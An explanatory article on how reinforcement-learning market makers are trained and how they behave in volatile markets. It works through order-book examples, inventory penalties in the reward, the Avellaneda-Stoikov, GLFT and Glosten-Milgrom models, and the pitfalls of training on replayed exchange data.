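# Reinforcement-learning market makers in volatile markets: how they are trained, how they behave and what risks they bring

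## What a market maker does and what a learning one has to learn

A market maker is a trader who posts a price to buy an asset and, at the same time, a slightly higher price to sell it. It makes its money from the difference. Because its offers stay open through the day, an investor can trade immediately without waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade. Traders call this service liquidity. On electronic exchanges, computer programs do much of the market making. A person can write such a program's pricing rule by hand or derive it from a mathematical model. A reinforcement-learning market maker learns its rule by trial and error. It tries quotes, receives a score for the results, and shifts towards the quotes that scored well.

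### The order book

Most exchanges match buyers and sellers through a limit order book, the list of orders waiting to trade. A limit order specifies whether to buy or sell, the quantity, and the worst price its owner will accept. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the best waiting orders on the other side. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner and Savani, 2018) gives a small example of a book, whose prices can be read as dollars and quantities as shares.

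| Price | Who is waiting | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 101.00 | sellers | 12 |
| 100.50 | sellers | 13 |
| 100.00 | buyers | 35 |
| 99.75 | buyers | 3 |
| 99.50 | buyers | 11 |

The best bid, the highest price anyone will pay, is 100.00. The best ask, the lowest price at which anyone will sell, is 100.50. The mid-price is halfway between them, at 100.25, and is a rough estimate of the share's value. A market maker that quotes at both prices has a spread of 0.50, which is the gap between its own bid and its own ask.

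Such a market maker might have one order in the book to sell 5 shares at 100.50 and another to buy 5 at 100.00. Of the 13 shares on offer at 100.50, 3 belong to a trader ahead of it in the queue and 5 to a trader behind it. A customer then sends a market order to buy 8 shares. The exchange fills the best-priced orders first and, at the same price, the oldest first, so the customer gets 3 shares from the first trader and 5 from the market maker, whose sell order is now completely filled. If the customer had ordered only 5 shares, the market maker would have sold 2. An order for 20 would have bought all 13 shares at 100.50 and 7 of the 12 at 101.00, raising the mid-price to 100.50.

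### A good round trip and a bad one

The market maker has received 502.50 dollars and owes 5 shares. Traders call its position its inventory and count owed shares as negative, so its inventory is now −5. A market order to sell then reaches the market maker's bid, and it buys 5 shares at 100.00 for 500.00 dollars. Its inventory is back at zero and it has 2.50 dollars left, which is 5 shares times the spread. Quotes set further apart earn more each time both fill. In Spooner and Savani's illustration, a trader quotes 100 shares at 101.00 and 99.50 and makes 150 if both orders fill. They may not fill, because a market order reaches those prices only after it has filled every order nearer the middle.

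The outcome changes if the customer is a different one who has learned that the company is about to report excellent results. The market maker sells 5 shares at 100.50 as before, but only more buyers arrive, and within minutes the best bid is 101.50 and the best ask 102.00. The market maker stops waiting for a seller and buys its 5 shares back at 102.00, paying 510.00 for what it sold for 502.50. The loss of 7.50 cancels the profit from three successful round trips.

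Two separate risks can produce that loss. Inventory risk is the chance that the price moves against whatever the market maker holds. A price swing can also bring a large gain, as Fernández Vicente (2025) observes in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*. If price moves are unrelated to who is trading, the gains and losses from inventory roughly cancel over many days, though results still vary from day to day. Adverse selection is the loss from trading with people who know better where the price is going. These losses don't cancel, because such people buy from the market maker just before the price rises and sell to it just before the price falls.

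The markout measures the second danger by comparing the price of each fill with the mid-price a short time later. For the bad sale above, it is 100.50 minus 101.75, or −1.25 a share. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) reports markouts after 30 seconds in three simulated markets, for a simple program that always posted 20 units split between the best bid and the best ask. The spread there is usually one tick (the smallest price step), so a fill in a market without informed traders should earn about half a tick. With only random traders present, the average was 0.45 ticks. Adding traders who react to an imbalance between the volumes waiting to buy and to sell lowered it to 0.26. Also adding traders who follow a smoothed version of that imbalance, and so create longer trends, lowered it to −0.06. The average fill in this last market therefore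 lost money even without any inventory mistakes by the program. Orders one tick further back still earned 0.59 ticks per fill there, though they filled less often.

Market makers usually reduce unwanted inventory by skewing their quotes. A market maker that owes 5 shares can move both its quotes up, to 100.25 for buying and 100.75 for selling. Its bid is now the best in the book, so the next seller will trade with it first, while buyers will go first to the other market makers, who are asking 100.50. It gets back to zero sooner but earns less, because buying the 5 shares at 100.25 leaves a profit of 1.25 dollars on the round trip instead of 2.50.

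Skewing does little to reduce losses from adverse selection and can increase them. Cheridito and Weiss tested a program that stays at the best prices and skews its order sizes rather than its prices, offering more on the side that reduces inventory. Against random traders, it earned an average of 4.26 ticks per unit of capacity, compared with 3.84 for the unskewed program, and had a clearly smaller standard deviation. Against the full mix of traders, it lost 1.44 on average while the unskewed program made 0.73, probably because its rebalancing trades tended to happen during adverse price moves. Their learning agent made 4.99 in that market. This shows that a rule based only on inventory can miss available profit, although the comparison somewhat favors the agent because the simulated traders act on imbalances in the order book, which the agent can see and the simple programs ignore.

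### What volatility changes

Volatility is the size of a price's movements over a given time, usually measured as the standard deviation of its changes. Inventory risk rises in proportion to it. If the mid-price typically moves by $0.10 in a minute, a market maker holding 5 shares faces swings of about $0.50 a minute. If it typically moves by $0.50, the swings are about $2.50, which is as much as the profit from a whole round trip.

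Volatility worsens adverse selection. If the market maker offers a share at 100.50, a customer who knows it is worth 100.35 won't buy, but one who knows it is worth 101.75 gains 1.25 on every share. Half the spread therefore protects the market maker against small pieces of private news but not large ones, which are more common when prices are volatile. Quotes also go stale faster, so even a customer with no private news can use a faster computer to trade at a price the market maker has not yet updated.

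Volatility leads human and automated market makers to widen their spreads and post smaller quantities. A November 2025 post on Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes this response in the market for US government bonds. Dyer and Fleming (2026), in *Treasury Market Liquidity Since April 2025*, found that trading conditions in that market worsened markedly when volatility rose after the tariff announcements of April 2025, and recovered quickly once the government partly reversed the tariffs.

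Yet turbulence often brings more customers too. *Tradeweb reports 22.4% increase in ADV for Q3* (Jakubowski, 2026) links a 46% rise in interest-rate derivatives trading on the platform Tradeweb to shifting central bank policy, uncertainty about inflation and geopolitical tension. A Chinese-language newspaper report, *城堡證券淨交易收入 前三季超過150億元* (星島日報, 2026), attributes busier trading at the market-making firm Citadel Securities to market turbulence. The firm took in more than 15 billion dollars of net trading revenue in nine months, above its total for all of 2025. This evidence is thin, since both reports are journalists' explanations of company results and neither separates the effect of volatility from everything else that changed. Still, market makers face a real dilemma, because a volatile hour can offer more fills at exactly the time when each fill is most dangerous, and quoting wider reduces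 both the danger and the business. Closed-form formulas settle this trade-off for idealised markets, while reinforcement learning is an attempt to settle it without building assumptions about how prices and orders behave into the quoting rule.

### The job as a learning problem

*An Electronic Market-Maker* (Chan and Shelton, 2001) was the first paper to treat market making as a reinforcement-learning problem. In a simulated market with informed and uninformed traders, its program learned to move prices in the direction of excess demand and to trade off profit against the width of its spread.

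Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the learning program, called the agent, observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. For a market maker, the state includes its inventory, the volumes waiting in the order book and some measure of recent volatility. Spooner and Savani's agent also observed the market's spread, the last move of the mid-price and the balance of recent buying and selling. The true state of the market also includes whether the next buyer is informed. No data feed shows this, so the agent has to infer it from evidence such as a run of buy orders.

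The action is usually the distance of each quote from the mid-price. Spooner and Savani allowed nine pairs of distances, measured in multiples of half the market's recent average spread, plus a tenth action that clears the agent's inventory with a market order. If the mid-price is 100.25 and the average half-spread is 0.25, the pair "2 for the ask, 5 for the bid" puts the ask at 100.75 and the bid at 99.00. This skew encourages buyers and discourages sellers. Their agent could not choose to leave the market. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, Lejmi (2026) gave an agent eighteen actions, including quoting on only one side and not quoting at all.

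The agent learns a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. To improve the policy, most methods also estimate a value function, which gives the total reward the agent can expect from a given state onwards if it keeps following that policy. This estimate is especially important in market making because rewards arrive late. The sale of 5 shares at 100.50, which was 0.25 above the mid-price, looked like a gain of 1.25 dollars at first, but the resulting loss came minutes later.

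Temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that Spooner and Savani used, deals with the delay by updating each value estimate using the reward received and the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the agent currently puts a value of 1.00 on quoting at the best prices with zero inventory. It quotes there, sells 5 shares and receives a reward of 1.25. It now owes 5 shares in a rising market, a state whose value it estimates at −0.75. The reward plus the value of the next state is 0.50, so the method moves the original estimate slightly towards that figure, say from 1.00 to 0.95. Over many repetitions, the value of the original quote comes to reflect the losses that follow it.

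Cheridito and Weiss instead used an actor-critic method, in which one neural network holds the policy and another estimates values. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the second network predicted, and less likely if worse. They ran 800 rounds of updates, each with 1,280 simulated ten-minute sessions, for a total of more than nineteen years of round-the-clock trading.

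### Rewarding profit and charging for inventory

The obvious reward is profit. Spooner and Savani tried it and found that it often made learning unstable, since an agent that scores points for any rise in its wealth also scores them for lucky bets on the direction of the price. A common correction subtracts a charge for inventory:

reward = ΔW − φ·q²

Here ΔW is the change in the market maker's wealth during the step (cash plus the value of its inventory), q is the inventory at the end of the step, and φ is a constant chosen by the designer. Ochedzan and Antulov-Fantulin (2026), in *The Impact of Market Informedness on Market Makers' Profitability*, use a reward of this form, with the inventory penalty scaled by the length of the step. They value inventory at the price at which the agent could close its position, which is stricter than using the mid-price. By this measure, the agent's gain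 right after the sale at 100.50 is zero instead of 1.25, because buying the shares back would cost 100.50 each.

If φ is 0.01, a step in which the market maker completes the good round trip raises its wealth by 2.50 and leaves its inventory at zero, so the reward is 2.50. In a second step, it has bought 20 shares and the price has drifted up. Its wealth rises by 4.00, but it still holds all 20 shares. The inventory penalty is 0.01 × 20² = 4.00, so the reward is zero even though this step made more money than the first.

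The formula squares the position because the variance of a position's value grows with the square of its size. Variance also grows with the square of volatility, but the formula doesn't include volatility. An agent that maximises the average of this reward therefore receives the same penalty for holding 20 shares on a quiet afternoon as in a crash. If upward and downward moves are equally likely, ΔW gives it no reason to hold less in the crash either. It will become more careful in volatile markets only if volatility also changes the flow of orders, for instance by bringing more informed customers, or if the designer lets φ rise with volatility.

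Some designers penalize the absolute size of the inventory rather than its square, as Gašperov and Kostanjčar (2022) do in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*. Cheridito and Weiss use the same kind of penalty. In their tests with random traders and a capacity of 2 units, it cut average earnings from 7.95 to 6.03 and their standard deviation from 8.20 to 2.81, a good trade-off for anyone who dislikes risk. With the full mix of traders, the standard deviation fell only from 3.55 to 2.40. They suggest that a fixed penalty controls inventory poorly when order flow depends on the state of the market, and propose one that adapts.

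φ can also be too large. Ganesh and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, used related penalties on swings in the value of the inventory. They had to set the size of these penalties by trial and error, because a very large one made the agent set its spread so wide that it stopped trading. Lejmi explains that a penalty on inventory is smallest when the agent holds none, which it can most reliably achieve by not trading.

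### Three things called "offline"

Training an agent by trial and error with real money for nineteen years is not feasible, so these agents do most or all of their learning before they trade in a live market. People call this offline training, a term that covers three procedures that differ in what happens when the agent tries something new. For example, an agent may need to estimate what an ask 0.50 above the mid-price would have earned when the best ask was 0.25 above it.

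In a simulator, the agent posts quotes and artificial customers respond by rules that the programmer wrote. Some simulators consist of a few equations, with a random path for the mid-price and a fill probability that falls as the quote moves away from the mid-price. Others contain many artificial traders and a working order book. The first kind generates training data quickly. Jerome and Savani (2022), in *Model-based gym environments for limit order book trading*, generated 1,000 simulated sessions in 0.2 seconds. But what the agent learns can be no better than the rules. Lejmi argues that simulators built from random price paths and fill probabilities tend to understate adverse selection. If the program draws prices and orders separately, no simulated customer buys because the price is about to rise.

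In replay, the software rebuilds the book from an exchange's records and inserts the agent's orders among the historical ones. The quote at 0.50 fills if a recorded buy order was large enough to reach it. Spooner and Savani trained their agent this way on eight months of 2010 data for ten securities. Such data includes informed traders because they were present in the market, but the recorded traders do what they did that day, whatever the agent quotes. Spooner and Savani defend this by noting that their agent's orders were tiny compared with total trading, which is reasonable for a small participant but less so for one whose quotes other traders would notice. They also had to assume that cancellations fell evenly along the queue, because their records showed when waiting orders disappeared from a price level but not which ones.

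The third procedure is learning from a log, and only this one is offline reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The log lists the states, actions and rewards of an earlier trader or program, and the learner cannot add to it. If the earlier program always quoted 0.25 from the mid-price, the log has no results for quoting 0.50. The learner can only extrapolate, and it cannot correct a wrong estimate until the policy trades for real.

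## What theory says about spreads when volatility rises

A market maker can calculate its quotes instead of learning them if prices and orders follow simple enough laws. The best-known calculation is in *High-frequency trading in a limit order book* (Avellaneda and Stoikov, 2008), which builds on Ho and Stoll's 1981 model of a single dealer.

### A risk-averse trader and random orders

In Avellaneda and Stoikov's model, the mid-price s follows a random walk with constant volatility σ. It is as likely to rise as to fall, and past moves don't help predict future ones. The variance of the price change between now (time t) and the end of trading (time T) is σ²·(T−t).

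Customers' orders reach a quote at random times, at an average rate of A·exp(−k·δ), where δ is the quote's distance from the mid-price. A is the rate for a quote at the mid-price, and k measures how quickly that rate falls as the quote moves away. With k = 1.5 per dollar, every extra 46 cents of distance halves the rate. Avellaneda and Stoikov derived this curve from research on how often large market orders occur and how far they move the price, though they note that researchers disagree about the effect on price.

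The trader maximises the expected value of −exp(−γW), where W is its wealth at time T and γ measures its aversion to risk. If wealth is normally distributed, this is the same as maximising average wealth minus γ/2 times its variance.

The argument then has two steps. The first finds what a share is worth to this particular trader. Suppose that a trading day is about to begin (T−t = 1), the mid-price is 100, σ is 2, γ is 0.1 and the trader holds 5 shares. If it kept them all day, the variance of their value would be 5² × 2² = 100, and at γ/2 = 0.05 it would count that risk as a cost of 5.00 dollars. Six shares would cost 7.20 and four would cost 3.20. A sixth share therefore adds 2.20 of risk, so the trader should pay at most 97.80 for it. Selling a share removes 1.80 of risk, so it can accept as little as 98.20. Halfway between these limits is the reservation price, here 98.00. In general:

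reservation price = s − q·γ·σ²·(T−t)

The gap between the two limits is γ·σ²·(T−t), or 0.40 in this case.

The second step adds a profit margin on each side, since a trade at either limit would leave the trader no better off. A wider margin earns more per fill but brings fewer fills. A trader who didn't mind risk would maximise the margin times exp(−k × margin), which gives a margin of 1/k, or 0.67. The risk-averse trader's margin is (1/γ)·ln(1+γ/k), or 0.65. It is the same for both quotes and for any inventory, because an extra cent of distance always cuts the fill rate by the same percentage. The gap plus the two margins gives:

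total spread = γ·σ²·(T−t) + (2/γ)·ln(1+γ/k)

In the example this is 0.40 + 1.29 = 1.69, with the bid at 97.15 and the ask at 98.85.

Avellaneda and Stoikov tested the formulas in 1,000 simulated sessions with the same parameters, A = 140 and no shares at the start. Their strategy earned 65.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.6. A strategy with the same average spread always centred on the mid-price earned 68.4, with a standard deviation of 12.7. Skewing therefore reduced the average profit by 5% and roughly halved the risk. For a far more cautious trader, with γ = 1, skewing reduced profit by 29%, from 44.0 to 31.4, and lowered the standard deviation from 11.0 to 5.0. These are best-case results because the simulated market met every assumption behind the formulas.

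### Doubling the volatility

If σ rises from 2 to 4 and nothing else changes, the spread goes from 1.69 to 2.89 and the reservation price falls from 98 to 92. The spread grows by 71%, while the skew (the distance from the mid-price to the reservation price) quadruples from 2 to 8.

The skew grows faster than the spread for two reasons. First, all of the skew comes from risk, which is proportional to σ², whereas most of the original spread was profit margin, which doesn't depend on σ. Second, the skew reflects the trader's whole inventory of five shares, while the risk part of the spread covers only the one share that the next trade will add or remove. The risk part therefore rises by 1.20 dollars, and the skew rises by five times as much. A trader with no inventory would widen its quotes without moving their centre.

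The cost of risk in the first step of the argument is (γσ²/2)·q² per unit of time. This is the inventory penalty φ·q² from a learning market maker's reward, with φ equal to γσ²/2. To make the agent behave like this trader, a designer would have to raise φ from 0.2 to 0.8 when σ doubled from 2 to 4.

At σ = 4, however, the formulas put the ask at 93.45, which is 6.55 below the mid-price. In a real order book, this order would trade immediately against the best bids, which would be close to 100. The formulas go wrong because they price the inventory as if the trader had to hold it until the end of the day.

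### Allowing for the chance to sell

In *Dealing with the Inventory Risk* (2011), Guéant, Lehalle and Fernandez-Tapia solved the same model more exactly. Their solution, known as GLFT, adds an inventory limit, so a trader stops bidding when holding the maximum number of shares and stops offering when short by that number. The limit turns the problem into a set of linear equations, one for each possible inventory, so a limit of 10 shares gives 21 equations. They also proved that the resulting quotes are optimal, which nobody had done for the 2008 formulas.

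The exact quotes hardly depend on the time until the close is near. Guéant and colleagues showed that the 2008 formulas are approximations for the last part of the session, and proposed others for the rest of it:

centre of the quotes = s − q·R

total spread = (2/γ)·ln(1+γ/k) + R

R = √[ (σ²·γ / (2·k·A)) · (1+γ/k)^(1+k/γ) ]

The profit margins are the same as before. R replaces γ·σ²·(T−t) as the price of risk and depends on A, the customer arrival rate. For a trader holding 5 shares, with the example's parameters and A = 140, the two sets of formulas compare as follows.

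| | σ = 2 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Avellaneda and Stoikov: centre | 98.00 | 92.00 |
| Avellaneda and Stoikov: spread | 1.69 | 2.89 |
| GLFT: centre | 99.74 | 99.48 |
| GLFT: spread | 1.34 | 1.39 |

The GLFT skew is only 0.26 at the lower volatility. A quote 0.65 from the mid-price fills about 53 times a day in this market, so the trader can expect to sell 5 shares long before the close and needs to offer only a small discount. When σ doubles, the skew doubles instead of quadrupling, because the bigger discount helps the trader sell its shares sooner and so bear the higher risk for less time.

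R depends on volatility and customer arrivals only through the ratio σ²/A. If volatility doubles but customers arrive four times as often, the GLFT quotes do not change. This partly answers how a market maker should quote in turbulent hours, when both risk and the number of customers rise.

Real spreads follow a similar pattern. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo's review *How markets slowly digest changes in supply and demand* (2008) reports that for 68 Paris stocks in 2002, the average spread was almost exactly proportional to volatility per trade (R² = 0.96). Volatility per trade is volatility per unit of time divided by the square root of the number of trades in that time. The pattern also appeared within the day. Hourly volatility was high at the open and again towards the close, but spreads kept falling because trading became more frequent. These data do not confirm GLFT, though, because the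 review explains the same relationship by the price moves that follow trades, without any inventory risk.

The GLFT spread in the table rises by only 4% when volatility doubles. That seems too little for a turbulent market, probably in part because the table keeps k at 1.5. When other traders withdraw their orders, each market order reaches further from the mid-price, so distant quotes fill more often and k falls. If k halved to 0.75 while σ doubled, the GLFT spread would be 2.65. A market maker who updates σ in a crisis but not k will therefore quote too narrowly.

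Adverse selection could account for another part. In a variant of the model, Guéant and colleagues let the price rise by ξ whenever a customer buys from the trader and fall by ξ whenever one sells to it. Each margin then grows by ξ/2, and R is multiplied by exp(kξ/4) because inventory takes longer to unload when quotes are wider. With ξ = 0.40, the spread at σ = 2 rises from 1.34 to 1.75.

To use these formulas, a firm has to estimate σ, A and k from market data and choose γ. In a one-day example using France Telecom shares, Guéant and colleagues picked a γ that kept the inventory within ten average-sized trades. They warn that A and k vary with the market's spread, and that the exponential fill curve suits only liquid stocks with small spreads.

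Despite these limits, the formulas are useful benchmarks for learned policies. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (Zimmer and Costa, 2025) compares its agent with Avellaneda and Stoikov's 2008 strategy. Beating that strategy is weaker evidence of skill than beating GLFT would be, because the two sets of formulas can differ so much far from the close. The formulas can also be used to train policies. *FinFlowRL* (2025), which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, includes Avellaneda and Stoikov's strategy among its expert models.

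### The spread as protection against informed traders

Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, explained the spread without relying on inventory risk. Their market maker is risk-neutral and has no costs, and competition drives its expected profit on every trade to zero. It still needs a spread because some of its customers know more than it does.

In their example, a share will turn out to be worth either 1 or 11 dollars. Suppose both values are equally likely, so the expected value is 6, and one customer in five knows the true value. The others buy or sell with equal probability, whatever the price. If the share is worth 11, 60% of customers will want to buy: the 20% who know, and half the 80% who don't. If it is worth 1, only 40% will. A request to buy therefore raises the probability of the high value from 50% to 60%, and the expected value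 from 6 to 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 1 = 7. The market maker has to ask 7 to avoid an expected loss on the sale. By the same reasoning, it bids 5.

The market maker breaks even on sales at 7. Out of every 100 customers, 40 uninformed ones buy and overpay by 1.00 on average, which earns the market maker 40. On average, 10 informed ones also buy and gain 4.00 each, which costs the market maker 40.

The spread of 2 is the informed share of customers, 20%, times the distance between the two possible values, 10. If that distance were 20, the spread would be 4. The spread therefore grows in proportion to σ, not σ², and inventory has no effect on it, as *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) points out in a comparison of the classic models. The volatility that matters here is uncertainty about something some customers already know, for instance just before a company reports its earnings. News that reaches everyone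 at once gives nobody an advantage over the market maker.

After selling a share at 7, the market maker starts from the new probability of 60%, and the same calculation gives a bid of 6.00 and an ask of 7.92. A market maker worried about inventory would also raise its quotes after a sale, so the two theories predict the same immediate response. However, an inventory skew disappears once the market maker has bought the share back, whereas a change in its estimate of the share's value lasts until new orders or news reverse it. In *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*, Das turned this kind of updating into an algorithm that uses the orders it receives to track a changing true value.

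Widening the spread may not be enough to protect the market maker. In another version of the example, uninformed customers care about the price: half of them would buy at the share's expected value, and none at twice that value. Suppose that 30% of customers are informed and that the high value has a probability of only one in ten, so the expected value is 2. At an ask of 3.00, the market maker would earn 17.50 from the uninformed and lose 24.00 to the informed for every 100 customers. Raising the ask to 3.40 would reduce the loss to 22.80 but also cut the earnings to 14.70. The market maker can't break even at any price that uninformed customers would pay, so it stops selling. Glosten and Milgrom note that such a shutdown prolongs itself, because trades carry private information into prices. The market stays closed until the informed traders leave or the news comes out some other way.

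The share of customers who are informed is hard to measure. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo estimated it at about 5% by putting typical numbers into the model, a spread of 0.1% at the start of the day and a daily volatility of 2%. They doubt that informed trading is confined to a small, well-informed group, since nearly all trades in liquid stocks seem to push the price a little. The market maker loses the same amount after a fill whether the customer predicted the price move or caused it.

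### Assumptions that volatile markets break

Lalor and Swishchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Market-Making*, argue that a learning agent has three advantages over such formulas: it needs no model of the market, it copes with many variables at once, and it can keep adapting. But their own agent still depended on a model, because it trained in a simulator with price jumps and clustered orders that ran on equations they had chosen. Learning removes an assumption from the quoting rule only if the training data don't rely on it either.

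Constant volatility is the easiest assumption to drop. Real volatility comes in bursts, and large jumps are much more common than they would be in a random walk with a fixed σ. An agent can learn to respond to volatility if it observes a recent measure of it and trains on turbulent periods as well as calm ones. Zimmer and Costa built a simulator in which large price moves make further large moves more likely. Recorded data are less helpful for the worst days because there are few of them.

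The inventory models also assume that buy and sell orders arrive independently and at the same average rate. In real markets, purchases tend to follow purchases and sales tend to follow sales, because large investors split their orders into small pieces and trade them over hours or days. During a sell-off, a market maker that counts on a buyer arriving soon will keep accumulating shares as the price falls. The result about σ²/A also fails, because the extra customers are all on one side. Uncertainty about demand also changes the best quotes. Capponi, Figueroa-López and Yu (2021) let customers' sensitivity to price vary at random and found that this weakened the motive to manage inventory. Spreads widened when this sensitivity and the prices investors would accept tended to be high at the same time. Learning is well suited to this problem because imbalances and runs of orders are visible in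 the order book and common in exchange records.

Avellaneda and Stoikov left out informed traders, and the GLFT variant gives every fill the same ξ, which treats them all as equally risky. Barzykin, Bergault and colleagues (2025) write in *Optimal Quoting under Adverse Selection and Price Reading* that earlier work rarely went beyond stylised toy models, and they propose a framework that lets market makers adjust their quotes to the risk of trading with better-informed customers. A learning agent could learn which order patterns precede losses, but only from data in which some customers trade ahead of price moves, such as exchange records. Simulators that draw prices and orders independently of each other don't produce such data.

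The inventory models assume that other traders do not change the fill curve in response to the market maker's quotes, and this is the hardest assumption to remove. Real rivals can infer the market maker's inventory from its skewed quotes, which is the "price reading" that Barzykin and colleagues add to their model. In volatile markets, rivals may also widen their own quotes or leave. Bouchaud, Farmer and Lillo describe how this can create a feedback loop in which wide spreads let single trades move the price further, and the added volatility widens spreads again. An agent cannot learn about such reactions from recorded data. It would need live trading or simulated rivals that respond realistically, and if those rivals are also learning, the problem becomes a game between dealers.

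## Training on recorded market data

A recording of an order book shows how traders responded to the orders in it, but not how they would have responded to an agent's orders. Anyone who trains a market maker on recorded data therefore has to guess what would have happened to the agent's quotes.

Even deciding whether a quote would have filled is hard. Suppose the record shows 12 shares on offer at 100.50, and the agent joins the queue with an order to sell 4. Other traders add 6 shares behind it and cancel 6, and then a customer buys 10. Spooner and Savani assume that cancellations are spread evenly through the queue, so 4 of the 12 shares ahead of the agent are cancelled, and the customer buys the remaining 8 and takes 2 from the agent. *Data-Driven Market-Making via Model-Free Learning* (Zhong, Bergstrom and Ward, 2020) always keeps the agent's order at the back of the queue, where it would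 sell nothing. *Consistent Time Travel for Realistic Interactions with Historical Data* (Ragel and Challet, 2024) ignores the queue and gives the agent a part of each trade in proportion to its order's size. The agent has 4 of the 16 shares on offer after the cancellations, so it sells a quarter of the 10 shares, or 2.5.

The reactions of other traders are even harder to guess. If the agent had sold 2 shares, a trader who sold 2 shares in the record would still have them and might soon offer them at a lower price. Other traders would also have seen 16 shares on offer instead of 12, and many trading programs respond to the balance between buy and sell orders in the book.

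Replaying recorded market data is valid under two conditions, according to Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) in *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*. The market's part of the state, such as prices and volumes, must develop the same way whatever the agent does, and the agent's private part, such as its cash and inventory, must follow from its actions by a known rule. An investor who occasionally buys a few shares at the market price nearly meets these conditions, but a market maker doesn't, because its quotes are part of the order book and nobody knows for certain which would have filled.

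The problem is probably worst in turbulent markets. The agent's order to sell 4 shares hardly matters next to 10,000 others, but if other market makers have withdrawn and only 12 other shares remain, it is a quarter of everything on offer at that price.

### Jumping to a matching moment

Ragel and Challet describe two usual ways of adding an agent's order to recorded market data. The first inserts the order just before the next recorded event and replays the later events unchanged, while the second replaces the next recorded event with the order. Replacement is exact if the agent does what the recorded trader did. Otherwise, the events that follow are reactions to an order that is no longer there. Both methods assume that a single order makes little difference, but real order books are sensitive to small changes, and the effects can last a long time.

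Their alternative, which they call time travel, looks for another moment in the record when somebody really did send such an order. Let X(t) be the state of the book at event t, and let X̃(t+1) be the state that the agent's order would produce. The software searches for a moment t′ that meets two conditions:

X(t′) = X(t)

X(t′+1) = X̃(t+1)

The first requires the same book before the order, and the second requires the same book after it. Training then continues from t′+1.

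For example, suppose that at 10:15 the spread is 0.05, there are more shares in buy orders than in sell orders, and the agent adds a buy order at the best bid. In the record, somebody cancelled an order at that point instead. The software finds that at 14:40 the spread was also 0.05, there were again more shares in buy orders than in sell orders, and a trader did add a buy order at the best bid. It moves the agent to 14:40, where the agent sees how real traders reacted to a real order of the same kind.

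Two order books are almost never identical, so Ragel and Challet compare only the spread and which side has more volume at the best price. They look for the right types of order within the next 20 events, in any sequence and of any size. If no moment that day has exactly the same spread, they accept the closest spread within 0.30 euros. If several moments qualify, they pick one at random, and if none does, they continue through the record as usual.

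They tested the idea on four days of trading in shares of the French oil company Total in January 2016, with about 200,000 events a day. The agent had five actions. It could place each of its two orders at the best or the second-best price, which gives four combinations, or it could trade away its whole inventory at once. It saw the spread, which side of the order book was heavier, and whether its own inventory was positive, negative or zero. For each day and each kind of replay, they trained 48 agents and then tested each one in both kinds. The average gains per decision, on days other than the training day, were as follows:

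| | Tested with jumps | Tested in recorded order |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with jumps | 13.2 | 6.1 |
| Trained in recorded order | 11.7 | 7.6 |

Agents trained and tested with jumps gained 74% more than agents trained and tested in recorded order (13.2 against 7.6). Most of that difference comes from the test, because agents trained in recorded order gained 11.7 when tested with jumps. Training with jumps raised the gain by 1.5 in the test with jumps but lowered it by 1.5 in the test in recorded order. Ragel and Challet conclude that replay in recorded order makes market making look harder than it is. They may be right, but they had no live trading results to show which test was closer to reality.

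This method breaks causality. The agent can move back in time and meet the same events twice. If it jumps from the morning to 14:40, what follows depends partly on what happened before 14:40 in the recording, which may be nothing like the morning the agent experienced. Allowing only forward jumps would avoid this, but it would use up the data quickly.

This is especially concerning in volatile markets because the matching ignores volatility. An agent can jump from a sell-off to a quiet afternoon with the same spread. Such jumps could break up the long price moves that hurt market makers most, which might be one reason gains were higher. Adding recent volatility to the matching conditions would help, but turbulent moments are rare and would then have few matches.

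### Two agents trained by replay

Spooner and Savani trained their agent on about 120 days of 2010 data and tested it on 40 later days. A reward based on profit alone was unstable, so they discounted the agent's gains from favourable price moves on its inventory. With a damping factor of 0.6, an agent that earns 1.25 from its spread and 4.00 from a favourable price move receives a reward of 1.25 + 0.4 × 4.00 = 2.85. Losses count in full, so if the price moves against it by the same amount, the reward is 1.25 − 4.00 = −2.75.

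Giving the agent more market data, including volatility, made it perform worse at first. A basic version that observed only its inventory and its current quotes lost money on average on three of the ten stocks. When Spooner and Savani added volatility and five other market variables, the agent lost on all ten, because there were now too many combinations of circumstances to learn about each one. They solved this by combining three value estimates, one from the agent's own variables (with a weight of 0.6), one from the market variables (0.1) and one from all of them together (0.3).

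The final agent made an average profit on seven stocks, broke even on one and lost on ING and Nokia, though both losses were small compared with the day-to-day variation. The agent earned more on average than a program that always quoted at a fixed wide distance on seven of the ten stocks, and it took much less inventory risk. Its average position in HSBC was 104 shares, compared with 2,678 for the fixed program. These averages cover all the test days, so they don't show how the agent did on the turbulent ones. Spooner and Savani left trading fees and delays for later research.

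Zhong and colleagues' study is older than most work in this field but is of historical interest because a trading firm took part. The firm wanted a simple strategy that didn't depend on speed, with at most one buy order and one sell order, both at the best prices. The data came from a heavily traded futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange in 2019. Once a second, the agent chose whether to quote on both sides, only the buy side, only the sell side, or neither.

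A full description of the order book would have had at least 10⁶⁰ possible states. The researchers reduced these to 200 by keeping only five facts:

- whether incoming sell orders exceeded the volume waiting at the best bid (yes or no)
- whether incoming buy orders exceeded the volume waiting at the best ask (yes or no)
- the direction and size of the latest mid-price move (five classes)
- the agent's inventory (five classes)
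- whether its accumulated profit was above a threshold (yes or no)

The first two facts served as a measure of volatility. To train the agent, the software repeatedly picked a random second from the record that matched a given market condition. It then gave the agent a random inventory and profit within the right class and calculated what each action would have earned. This method also jumps around the record, but it doesn't look for a moment when somebody sent an order like the agent's.

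The resulting policy tended to quote on the busier side, buying when many others were selling. It kept its inventory near zero and often cancelled all its orders when its profit was low. Buying when many others are selling gets many orders filled, but in a long sell-off the policy would keep buying as the price falls until it reaches its inventory limit. As a further protection, the backtest closed all positions if losses grew too large.

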